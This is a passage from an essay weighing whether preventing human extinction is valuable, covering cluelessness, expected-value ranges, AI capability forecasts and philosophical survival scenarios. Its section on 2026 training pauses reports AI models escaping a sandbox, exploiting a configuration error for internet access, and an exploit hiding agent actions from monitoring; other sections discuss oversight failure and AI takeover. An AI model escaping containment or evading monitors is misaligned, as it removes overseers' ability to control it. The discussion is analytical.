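Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), rejects two ways to dismiss this problem. One is to assume that effects fade over time, but even trivial acts have lasting effects because they change who is born. The other is to assume that the many good and bad effects will roughly balance. They probably won't, for the same reason that someone who takes 10,000 steps, each left or right at random, typically ends up around 100 steps from the start. The more independent effects there are, the larger the overall difference is likely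 to be.

Greaves's solution is to look at expected value instead. If the bandit has no more reason to think that sparing the woman will lead to a tyrant than that killing her will, he should assign the two possibilities the same probability. They then cancel out in expectation, and he can decide based on what he knows, which is that she will live if he spares her. Greaves calls such cases simple cluelessness.

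This solution needs a principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when we have no more evidence for one than for another. The principle can contradict itself. If you know only that I'm about to take a book from a shelf, the chance of a red cover might seem to be a half, because the book is either red or not red. But if there are ten possible colours, it might equally seem to be a tenth. Greaves thinks the principle is still safe enough in cases like the bandit's. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disagrees, arguing that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails.

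*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, explores applying the same reasoning to K. It points out that estimates of the future's value assume life will stay good for millions of years, far longer than any forecast is reliable. It argues that if we know nothing about the distant future, good and bad futures are equally likely and K is zero.

The long-run gain from preventing extinction then disappears, and the remaining benefit is mainly preventing the deaths of people alive today. On the earlier figures, malaria nets would then save more lives than the $1 billion AI project. The preprint similarly finds that some global health charities would do more good for the same money.

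But if good and bad futures are equally likely, K is zero only if they are also equally large. We may also know something about the general direction of events even when we can't forecast them individually. For example, we can't predict the weather in Europe on a particular day next July, but we know it will probably be warmer than in January. The desire for happiness might similarly make a good future more likely. The preprint calls complete ignorance plausible but partial ignorance more likely.

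### When there are reasons on both sides

Complex cluelessness arises when we have reasons to expect good effects and reasons to expect bad ones, but can't say how they compare. Greaves argues that the principle of indifference doesn't apply in these cases because the evidence isn't symmetrical.

Whether survival is good looks like a complex case. We have some reason to expect a good future because people want to help each other, but also some reason to expect a bad one because of how they treat animals. We have no grounds for assuming that these reasons balance exactly, and we don't know which is stronger.

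That is different from K being zero. If two options are exactly equal, any small improvement to one makes it the better option. Suppose you can't decide whether to become a doctor or a musician. If the two careers were exactly equal for you, a $10 bonus for choosing medicine would be enough to make you choose it. It almost certainly wouldn't be, which suggests you never thought they were equal.

One way to represent this kind of doubt is to use a range of probabilities. Suppose surviving futures are either good, worth +1, or equally bad, worth −1. If p is the probability of a good future, then:

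K = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

If we can say only that p lies between 0.4 and 0.7, then K lies between −0.2 and +0.4. Because K could be positive or negative, we can't say whether survival is good or bad in expectation.

Higher stakes don't resolve the uncertainty, because they widen the range of possible expected values in both directions. If the future holds 10¹⁴ lives that are either all good or all bad, the AI project's 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing extinction is worth between −200 million and +400 million good lives. The project also saves 80,000 people alive today in expectation, but that is far too few to determine whether its overall value is positive.

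The answer could change if good futures were better than bad futures are bad. At the bottom of the range, where p is 0.4, K is positive if the ratio of good to bad is above 1.5. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument might support a ratio that high, since people who deliberately create happiness could produce more of it than indifferent people produce suffering by accident. Someone who gives suffering twice the weight of happiness would need the ratio of happiness to suffering to be above 3.

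To decide what to do given a range of probabilities, we also need a decision rule. One permissive rule forbids an option only if another is better at every probability in the range. As far as the long run is concerned, this rule allows us either to prevent extinction or not to. A cautious rule based only on the worst value in the range would count against preventing extinction, and an optimistic rule would favor it.

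### Possibilities we haven't thought of

Even to give a range, we need a reasonable list of what might happen. DiGiovanni (2025) argues that we don't have one, because many important possibilities have never occurred to anyone and we understand many others only in vague outline. He concludes that our estimates of an action's total effects are too indeterminate for us to tell whether the action makes the world better overall.

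This worry has some historical support. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that people in the past who tried to estimate the value of the future might not have considered that animals matter, or known there was a universe to settle. Their estimates would have left out most of what now seems to determine that value.

For example, suppose the futures we can describe have a combined probability of 80% and an average value of +0.5, so they contribute +0.4 to K. Futures we haven't thought of make up the remaining 20%, and as far as we can tell their average value might be anywhere between −5 and +5. They contribute between −1 and +1, so K lies between −0.6 and +1.4. A fairly small chance of an unforeseen future can outweigh all the futures we have considered.

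If we had no information about the unforeseen possibilities, we could reasonably hope that they cancel, as they do in Lenman's case. But the considerations people have discovered so far are some evidence about the ones they have missed, and they don't point clearly in one direction. Developments that were hard to foresee include good ones, such as the abolition of slavery, and bad ones, such as the rise of factory farming. DiGiovanni therefore thinks this is another complex case.

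This is a serious problem for any attempt to improve the far future, not just for preventing extinction, and that includes DiGiovanni's own goal of reducing suffering. It also applies to distributing malaria nets if we count all their effects.

### Setting aside what we can't judge

Bracketing is a proposal for justifying ordinary decisions by setting aside the effects we are clueless about and acting on the rest. We know that malaria nets save children but have no idea how they will affect the world in a thousand years, so on this view we should buy the nets because they save children.

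If we are clueless about the value of future generations, bracketing means setting them aside and counting only the deaths of the roughly 8 billion people that extinction would kill. Preventing those deaths is still extremely important, but the 10¹⁴ future lives no longer count in favour of doing so. In the earlier comparison, the malaria nets would again do more good than the AI project.

The rule also has a technical problem, because its answer can depend on how we group the effects. Suppose a dam would benefit village A by 5 units. It would also benefit either village B or village C by 10 and harm the other by 20, but we have no idea which. If we consider each village separately, we are clueless about B and about C, so we set both aside and build the dam for the sake of A. But B and C together are certain to lose 10, so the three villages would be worse off by 5 overall. A good version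 of bracketing needs a way of grouping effects that prevents such mistakes, and it isn't obvious how to choose one.

Setting aside future people may also seem odd when the decision is mostly about them. A government that doesn't know whether a reform will help or harm the next generation wouldn't usually judge it only by its effects on pensioners. The best defence of bracketing is probably that the alternatives are to do nothing in particular or to trust a guess.

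### Why not use a best guess?

Many people would trust the guess. In the example with a range from 0.4 to 0.7, they would take roughly the midpoint, 0.55, which makes K +0.1. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, the AI project would then be worth 100 million good lives, 400 times as many as the nets would save.

They can point out that we have to act anyway, and that doing nothing is also a choice with long-run effects. The ends of a range are at least as arbitrary as a single number, because if we can't defend 0.55 exactly, we can't defend 0.4 or 0.7 exactly either. We also often make useful guesses from little evidence. An investor in a new company may have very little evidence about how it will do, but she still has to decide how much to pay for it.

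Trammell (2019) notes in *Simplifying cluelessness* that some people aren't convinced that someone with a range of probabilities faces an importantly different decision from someone who has exact probabilities and thinks the outcome could be very good or very bad. He thinks cluelessness is real however we describe it, so he sketches an account that doesn't need ranges.

The objection to best guesses is that too much depends on differences between them that nobody can justify. Two thoughtful people with the same evidence might guess 0.45 and 0.6, which give K values of −0.1 and +0.2. The first should regard preventing extinction as a long-run disaster, and the second should regard it as one of the best things anyone can do. We also can't learn from bad guesses the way an investor learns from losing money, because we never find out whether our guesses about the next million years were any good.

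A best guess may still be a reasonable basis for action, since nobody has found a clearly better one, but it is a much weaker basis for claiming that survival is obviously valuable.

### Whether permanence helps

People who think extinction is different in kind might say that cluelessness doesn't apply to it, because we can foresee its main distant effect, unlike that of the school-leaving law.

This is a real difference. If nothing replaces us, we even know that the future after extinction is worth roughly zero. But to know whether preventing extinction is good, we have to compare that zero with the value of the future in which people survive, which we can't evaluate. Similarly, someone deciding whether to leave a job can know exactly what she will earn if she stays and still not know whether the new job will be better.

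So if we know the effect is permanent, we know how long it lasts but not its sign. Suppose K lies between −0.2 and +0.4 for a future of a given length, and we then learn that the future will be a thousand times longer but otherwise similar. K now lies between −200 and +400, so the question matters a thousand times as much, but we are no closer to knowing whether K is positive or negative.

In one respect, preventing extinction is harder to evaluate than everyday acts. When we help a stranger across the road, the unknown effects plausibly cancel out. We can't say the same about preventing extinction, because it systematically leads to more people, more animals in their care and perhaps more digital minds. We have substantial reasons to think this would be wonderful and substantial reasons to think it would be terrible.

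## What near-term AI predictions leave open

People can soon check forecasts about AI over the next year or two, unlike guesses about the next million years. It is natural to hope that good short-term forecasts would lead, step by step, to good decisions about the far future. The second person in the exchange denies this, and the denial is most convincing if we separate four questions that people often run together:

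1. What will AI be able to do, and when?
2. How likely is an existential catastrophe?
3. Which actions make a catastrophe less likely?
4. Which actions make the future better if we survive?

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the next, as the earlier formula for what an action achieves shows. The formula adds the gain from making catastrophe less likely to the gain from making the surviving future better, and has no term for what AI can do. An estimate of the risk gives us the chance of avoiding catastrophe if we do nothing special, but not how much a particular action would change that chance. Even if we knew that, we still wouldn't know what the action would do to the future in which people survive.

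### How well people predict what AI can do

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario with dates and numbers for AI progress over the next three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed in 2025. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%.

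Some predictions did much better than others. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own group's work, and the overall figure depends on how they average the results. Still, the published predictions were specific enough to fail badly, and most were roughly right about the direction of change but too fast.

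The group's more recent forecasts have moved a lot. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's date to mid-2028 and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, they made only slight changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) and said they felt somewhat more confident.

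Less than three months later, they were surprised by the results of an 11-week study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the original rate of 1 gives roughly 1.7, the figure Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the speed-up from AI itself. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

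They now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. Roughly, they mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human team in the world without AI. Their methods still give different medians, from February 2027 to mid-2028. The 2025 Metaculus forecasts mentioned earlier were far more cautious.

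Outsiders can't fully check the evidence behind this change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help other developers go faster too.

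Knowing that the November forecast was exactly right would be very useful, because it would rule out any plan that takes ten years to work, but we still wouldn't know whether these systems will kill anyone. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that if AI begins to improve itself this soon, everyone will probably die. This conclusion depends on a further premise about what the systems will aim at and whether people can control them. Lifland and colleagues supply one by saying that companies are not on track to align such a system. They may be right, but extrapolating benchmark scores could not establish that.

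### From capabilities to the chance of catastrophe

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a way to see how much a capability forecast contributes to an estimate of the risk. They begin with an argument that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. For humanity to survive, one of the premises has to fail, and they describe four ways in which this could happen:

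- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, so nobody ever builds AI that is powerful enough.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy us.
- **Oversight:** some powerful AI does have such goals, but people can reliably detect it and switch it off.

They compare these to four coin tosses. If the first coin lands heads, humanity survives, and if it lands tails, humanity tosses the next. Only four tails in a row lead to destruction. If a, b, c and d are the chances that each of the four saves us, given that those before it have failed, then:

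Chance of destruction = (1 − a) × (1 − b) × (1 − c) × (1 − d)

"Destruction" here means that, within a few thousand years, humans go extinct, their population falls drastically and lastingly, or AI leaves them unable to make meaningful choices. The table gives Cappelen and colleagues' examples of people with different views. The last column shows the recalculated result for someone who has learned that a technical plateau certainly won't happen.

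| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction | If there is no technical plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 24% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

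A perfect forecast of what AI will be able to do would raise all five people's estimates of the long-run risk, but the estimates would still range from one in a thousand to nearly three in four. All five could have made identical predictions about AI in 2025 and 2026 and scored equally well. A good record on near-term questions therefore gives us little reason to trust one person's view of the long-run risk over another's.

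Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable. Suppose there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus saves us. To keep the risk of destruction below 5%, we would then need at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works if they don't. This is a helpful way to make optimists say what they are relying on. But the probabilities in the table are illustrations, and because the formula multiplies them, modest disagreements at each stage produce enormous ones at the end. Someone who puts each chance of survival somewhere between 5% and 25% should put the risk anywhere between 32% and 81%. (The paper gives the lower figure as 24%, which seems to be a slip, since 0.75⁴ is about 0.32.)

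The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the list may leave out some ways to survive, so the method gives an upper bound on the risk. For example, in a world with many superhuman AIs, those that share our values might restrain those that don't. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the point but doubt that it changes much. They compare their method to listing the reasons a friend might miss a party, such as illness or a babysitter who cancelled. The list may be incomplete, but it would be odd if the real reason weren't on it.

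The comparison with friends missing parties is a bit too reassuring, because we have all seen that happen many times and nobody has seen a species share its planet with superhuman AI. The moderate optimist's 6.25% risk falls to 5% if there is a 20% chance that something unlisted saves us when all else fails, and to 1.25% if that chance is 80%.

### Different ways to survive, different things to do

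Even if everyone agreed that the risk of extinction was, say, 20%, they could still disagree about how to lower it. According to Cappelen and colleagues, what we should do depends on which way of surviving is most likely to work.

| How we survive | Main difficulty | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Progress has been fast, and AI may speed up AI research | Very little, so people can work on smaller harms such as misinformation |
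| Cultural plateau | Everyone would have to agree, although each country and company gains by cheating | Turning accidents into support for a ban |
| Alignment | AIs and people will compete for resources and control | Better training methods, and treating AIs as partners with rights |
| Oversight | It would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years | Tools to detect and disable dangerous systems |

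Some of these measures conflict. If our best hope is that AIs will tolerate us, constantly watching them and threatening to switch them off could turn them against us. If our best hope is oversight, giving AIs rights could make it harder to disable the dangerous ones.

The clearest conflict is over accidents, because preventing one could allow a worse one later. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 an AI system could destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it, so nobody bans further research. By 2040 companies have built a system that can get past the safety technology, and it destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned the research in time.

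Suppose the city has 100,000 people. With 8 billion people alive, the safety technology would take more lives than it saved, in expectation, if it raised the risk of extinction by more than one in 80,000. If we also count 10¹⁴ future lives, the threshold falls to about one in a billion. Nobody can estimate the political effects of a disaster that precisely. A disaster might lead to a ban, but it might also lead governments to take over AI research and race each other in secret. So we can be sure that the technology would save the city without knowing whether it makes extinction more or less likely.

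Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that we should let accidents happen, because preventing any one of them would certainly save lives and might barely change the chance of a ban. They recommend what they call accident leveraging, which means being ready to push for a ban when an accident or near miss happens anyway. They also think people who take this approach may have reason to prefer laws that make companies pay for harm to laws that require a licence, since licences are more likely to prevent accidents.

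It's uncertain whether accidents would lead to a lasting ban on AI, and no ban that followed an accident has lasted a thousand years. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and nuclear accidents made reactors much harder to build. But cars kill over a million people a year and air pollution kills about 7 million, and there is no general ban on cars or polluting machines.

Two critics, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, suggest that mass unemployment from rapid automation could turn the public against AI more effectively than an accident could. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such unrest has usually delayed technology without stopping it, as happened when the Luddites opposed textile machines. Workers who lose their jobs in the United States also have little influence on policy in China. And once an economy depends on AI, giving it up will be harder.

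Alignment may be less demanding than it sounds, since humanity could survive if powerful AIs were merely indifferent to us and left Earth to explore space. But Cappelen and colleagues argue that an AI that leaves is no use to the company that built it, so the company would try again until it had one that stayed and worked. Rory Svarc points out that conflict needn't end in destruction, since countries with opposing goals mostly coexist. But they coexist partly because each can hurt the others, and people may have no way to deter an AI far more powerful than they are.

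Small risks of oversight failing add up over time, as small risks to survival do in Thorstad's model. If an AI escaped control and destroyed humanity with a probability of only 0.1% a year, we would have about a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. AI could help improve the safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect them to be sometimes ahead of the dangers and sometimes behind. New abilities would sometimes appear before anyone knew how to control them, and one such period could be enough for AI to destroy humanity.

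### When safety measures might make things worse

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, takes the worry about accidents further. In its example, you are watching a rock climber who you are certain will fall. She is four feet up and asks you for chalk to improve her grip. Chalk is a safety device, but it won't stop her from falling eventually. You shouldn't give it to her, because it will only let her climb higher first, and she may die when she would otherwise have broken an ankle.

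Their argument about AI has the same form:

1. We are sure that a serious safety failure will occur, meaning one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't do it.

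It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments or locking the front door, because instruments don't grow more dangerous the longer they work safely.

Suppose, for example, that an AI failure this year would kill 10,000 people, and that each year of delay would make the first failure ten times as deadly. A safety measure that delayed the failure by three years would raise the death toll from 10,000 to 10 million. If the measure might also prevent the failure altogether, it would need more than a 99.9% chance of doing so to reduce expected deaths.

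Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the premise that a failure is certain, because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment, and that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction, which requires no precision. They compare safety to aiming at a target, where hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye.

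Others reply that we can make failures less harmful, as a safety net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures such as developing antiviral drugs, and they concede that some measures both prevent failures and soften them. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher but also give her something to grab if she fell, so a higher climb with handles could be safer overall. However, deaths can't be reversed, and they think such measures would also have to be almost perfect against more powerful AI.

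The most important reply is that the argument is based only on the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this reply with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much bigger, but of course you should still do it.

An accident doesn't usually end a technology the way a fall usually ends a climb. In the numerical example, if the company that built the AI repairs it after the small failure and carries on, the 10 million may die three years later anyway. Refusing the safety measure would then have added 10,000 deaths and saved nobody.

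Cappelen and colleagues answer that in the village case, saving the village has no effect on the town or the city by stipulation. In reality, an early disaster might make a later one less likely. Safety might also attract investment and so bring the final disaster forward.

That is possible. In the example, 10,000 deaths are so few beside 10 million that the choice depends almost entirely on whether the safety work or the shock of an early accident is more likely to prevent the later catastrophe. If the safety work has a 5% chance of preventing it and the accident a 2% chance, we should do the safety work. If the chances are reversed, the argument succeeds. The four premises don't establish which estimate is closer to the truth. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion, and leave it to people who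 work on safety to say which premise they reject.

### What the 2026 pauses achieved

OpenAI's recent training pauses show that a measure can have a clear immediate effect but a disputed long-run one. In August 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, another research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models.

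The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found several ways out, including unknown flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI fixed these before resuming training on 1 October. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had also found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups hadn't verified this.

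OpenAI closed some real security holes, which is good if oversight is how we will survive. Anyone hoping for a ban could say that the repairs let the company go back to building more powerful systems while the public lost interest. The pause also gives some evidence about whether accidents stop AI from becoming more capable. This accident delayed training for less than two weeks, but it was tiny compared with the disasters Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne have in mind, so we can't infer much about their effects.

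Other developers also matter. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, when METR was already examining how much faster the company had become. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, did not. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause first, then an international agreement. They and their opponents could agree on every forecast about AI in 2027 and still disagree about what a pause would lead to.

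### How we survive affects what survives

Some futures in which we survive could be much better than others. *AI Survival Stories* describes a route to a ban on AI in which people in power realise that AI could upset an order that favours them, so they forbid it to protect their authority. Like the world government in the earlier bioterrorism example, such a regime could make us more likely to survive but make the future worse if we do.

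Cappelen and colleagues count two other possibilities as survival. AIs might rule the Earth and leave people to flourish in something like a wildlife refuge, or people might escape to planets the AIs don't want. Both are successes for someone who cares only that humanity continues, but on the total view either could still mean losing most of the future's value.

Whether there should be one dominant AI or many raises a similar problem. Cappelen and colleagues describe a simple model, which we can illustrate by giving any superintelligent AI a 50% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity is equally likely to get everything or be destroyed. If there are many and they bargain peacefully, about half are aligned, so humanity is sure to survive with about half of all resources. Someone who simply adds up good lives might value these two prospects about equally, but most people would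 strongly prefer the guaranteed half. That preference could easily reverse if the AIs fought, or if the misaligned ones were stronger because nobody had limited them for safety.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises the possibility that people survive but have bad lives because AIs leave them too few resources. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this is likely. They argue that if competition pushed AIs to leave us only enough to subsist, it would probably push them to take that too. This reply is somewhat persuasive, but it concerns only human welfare. K also depends on the welfare of animals and perhaps of digital minds, and a plan that keeps humans alive and comfortable might do nothing for either.

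### Whether not knowing is a reason to go ahead

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people should stop trying to argue their way through such questions. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he points out that nobody who saw the first printing presses had much idea what they would lead to. Printing helped bring about modern science, but also religious wars and the writings of Hitler and Mao. He thinks people can predict the near-term effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly, but nobody can predict its medium- or long-term effects. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely, including the one where AI kills everyone.

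Cowen also argues that intelligent people become pessimistic because it is much easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a complicated new society would hold together. The longer people argue about the future, he says, the more the simple story of destruction impresses them. *AI Survival Stories* partly answers this by asking optimists to describe how we survive, and it finds that their stories can be just as speculative.

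He doesn't want people to ignore AI safety, and has paid for some research on it, but he opposes slowing down and concludes that "we should take the plunge." He argues that the calm decades most living Americans remember, with little radical technological change and American dominance abroad, are ending anyway, so America can't keep things as they are. He thinks AI might help with other dangers to humanity and prolong American leadership. He also sees no prospect of international cooperation, and thinks China may build the decisive systems if America waits.

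Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He asks what we would think if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. The situation would be extremely uncertain, but nobody would find that reassuring.

He then considers a better version of Cowen's argument, that AI probably won't kill everyone because inventions hardly ever do. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since farming began has destroyed humanity. But one could also say that more intelligent human-like species have replaced older ones about a dozen times, and the older species died out each time. The first comparison suggests a risk near 0% and the second a risk near 100%, and uncertainty alone gives us no reason to choose either.

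Alexander objects to giving death a 1% chance just because it is one possibility among a hundred. He argues that we could make the number as small as we liked by inventing more possibilities. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, but adding these to the list doesn't make us any safer. The same problem arose with the colour of the book on the shelf, where the probability depended on how we divided up the options.

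A danger may be unproven only because nobody has studied it, so a lack of proof may be a poor reason to treat it as unreal. Alexander recalls that early in the coronavirus outbreak, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when they meant that nobody had studied it. He estimates a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction.

Alexander is right that if we can't say what will happen, we can't say that extinction is unlikely, so Cowen needs an argument for calling it a "distant possibility". But Alexander goes too far when he adds that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. We might be totally uncertain whether AI will kill everyone, make everyone happy or leave things much as they are, and these three outcomes can't all have a probability of 50%. His own estimate of 33% must depend on his other reasons for worrying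 about AI, which he doesn't give in this reply.

The part of Cowen's argument that holds up is its warning about long chains of prediction, which also applies to his own conclusion. When he says that the good effects of AI will considerably outweigh the bad, or that it matters who builds it first, he is predicting the long-run effects of a radical technology. Someone consistently agnostic about those effects would have no more reason to go ahead with AI than to wait.

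Alexander's reply also leaves open what to do. If the chance that the starship will kill us is one in three, we have an excellent reason to prepare for its arrival. But we could hide, send a friendly message or fire every missile we have, and firing might start the war we feared.

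## Keeping humanity alive as a needed starting point

The starting-point argument seems to avoid most of these difficulties. We don't have to know how good the future will be to see that dead people can't improve it. But people who say "we have to survive first" may mean any of three things:

1. Humans can't shape a future that has no humans in it.
2. If humanity survives, later people who know more can decide what to do, whereas extinction takes the decision away from them.
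3. People with very different moral views can all agree that humanity should survive.

The claim about humans shaping the future is certain, but it gives very little guidance on what to do. The other two claims are more useful but easier to dispute.

### Why being necessary isn't enough

A good human future also requires oxygen, but nobody concludes that charities should work on the oxygen supply before anything else, because it isn't in danger. Similarly, if humanity had a 99.9% chance of surviving this century, work on survival could raise that chance by at most a tenth of a percentage point, however much depended on survival.

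Meeting a necessary condition may also do nothing to make a good outcome more likely. You can't win a chess tournament without turning up, but turning up won't help if you have never learned the rules.

P × K is zero if either factor is zero, so both are necessary. If that is a reason to put survival first, someone who cares most about the quality of the future could equally insist that we must first make sure it will be worth having. Showing that a factor is necessary therefore doesn't establish that the next dollar should go to it.

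The word "first" is also misleading, because survival is not a stage we can finish. Humanity has to survive this century, then the next, and the risk will never be exactly zero. If we put off other goals until survival was certain, we would never pursue them.

### What most moral views agree on

Nearly every position discussed so far opposes killing everyone. People who hold the total view usually want future people to exist, those who hold person-affecting views want to save the people alive now, and Frick and Scheffler want humanity to continue. Even DiGiovanni, who doubts that the future will be good on balance, argues against causing extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that efforts to reduce extinction risk look good on most views that judge actions by their consequences.

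But they add that the value of these efforts ranges from neutral on some of those views to extremely positive on others. To set priorities, we need to know how much survival matters as well as whether it is good. People who count future lives and people who count only those alive today agree that extinction would be terrible, but they choose differently between malaria nets and the $1 billion AI project and accept different risks from AI.

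Survival may not be the aim with the widest support. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* pointed out that preventing extinction is bad if the future would be worse than nothing, whereas preventing a permanently bad society seems good either way. The post's author replied that a bad permanent society might prevent a worse one. That is possible but would be unusual, while many people seriously doubt that the future will be good.

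### The value of keeping a choice open

The claim about later decisions relies on an idea from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that preserving wild land is worth something extra if we may later learn how valuable it is. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original case was an irreversible decision to develop the land.

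Suppose a government could flood a valley to build a dam worth $60 million. The wild valley will turn out to be worth either $100 million or nothing, with equal probability, so on average it is worth $50 million and the dam looks better. But if a study would reveal the valley's true value, the government could wait for the result, then keep the valley if it is worth $100 million and build the dam if it is worth nothing. Waiting would yield $80 million on average, $20 million more than building now. If the government builds the dam at once, the study can't help, because nobody can restore the valley.

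If the delay costs $25 million, however, waiting is worth only $55 million and the government should build now, even though the information is still worth $20 million. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes Arrow and Fisher's "quasi-option value", which is the value of learning if we preserve the land, from what he calls the Dixit–Pindyck option value, which is the net value of preserving it. An option can therefore have a high quasi-option value and still not be worth keeping open.

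Learning also has to be possible. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that we gain nothing by delaying if we can't resolve our ignorance. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* says that waiting can be better only if we expect to decide better later or the action itself to become better. It also notes that reversibility is a matter of degree.

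### Safety first, then reflection

Extinction, like flooding the valley, can't be undone, but if humanity survives and things go badly, people may still be able to change course. Bostrom (2013) applied this reasoning to moral uncertainty. He argued that if we are deeply unsure what we should ultimately aim for, there is great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it.

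He hoped humanity would not only survive but also gain great powers and tend to use them wisely, and he argued that we must prevent every existential catastrophe to get there. A permanent tyranny would be such a catastrophe even if people survived, because they couldn't steer their future. His argument therefore supports preventing existential catastrophe more directly than it supports preventing extinction.

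In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that humanity first reach safety, meaning a low level of existential risk that stays low. It should then undertake a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best, and only afterwards try to create that future. MacAskill, who also promoted the idea, describes the long reflection in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) as a stable period, safe from calamity, in which people debate the nature of the good life and work out what the most flourishing society would be.

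On a long enough timescale, we lose very little by delaying. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, 10,000 years of reflection would use up 0.001% of them. If we don't know what a good future is, it seems sensible to find out before we decide what to fill the galaxy with.

But no group could be allowed to settle the stars or build an uncontrolled superintelligence before the debate was over. Whoever enforced that rule would need enormous power for a very long time. They might use it to control the debate, or refuse to give it up afterwards.

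### What a chance of repair is worth

We can put numbers on the hope that later people will correct our mistakes. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 40% chance of a good future, worth +100, and a 60% chance of a bad one, worth −100. Extinction is worth 0. Let s be the chance that people end or repair a bad future early enough for it to count as 0 as well. Then:

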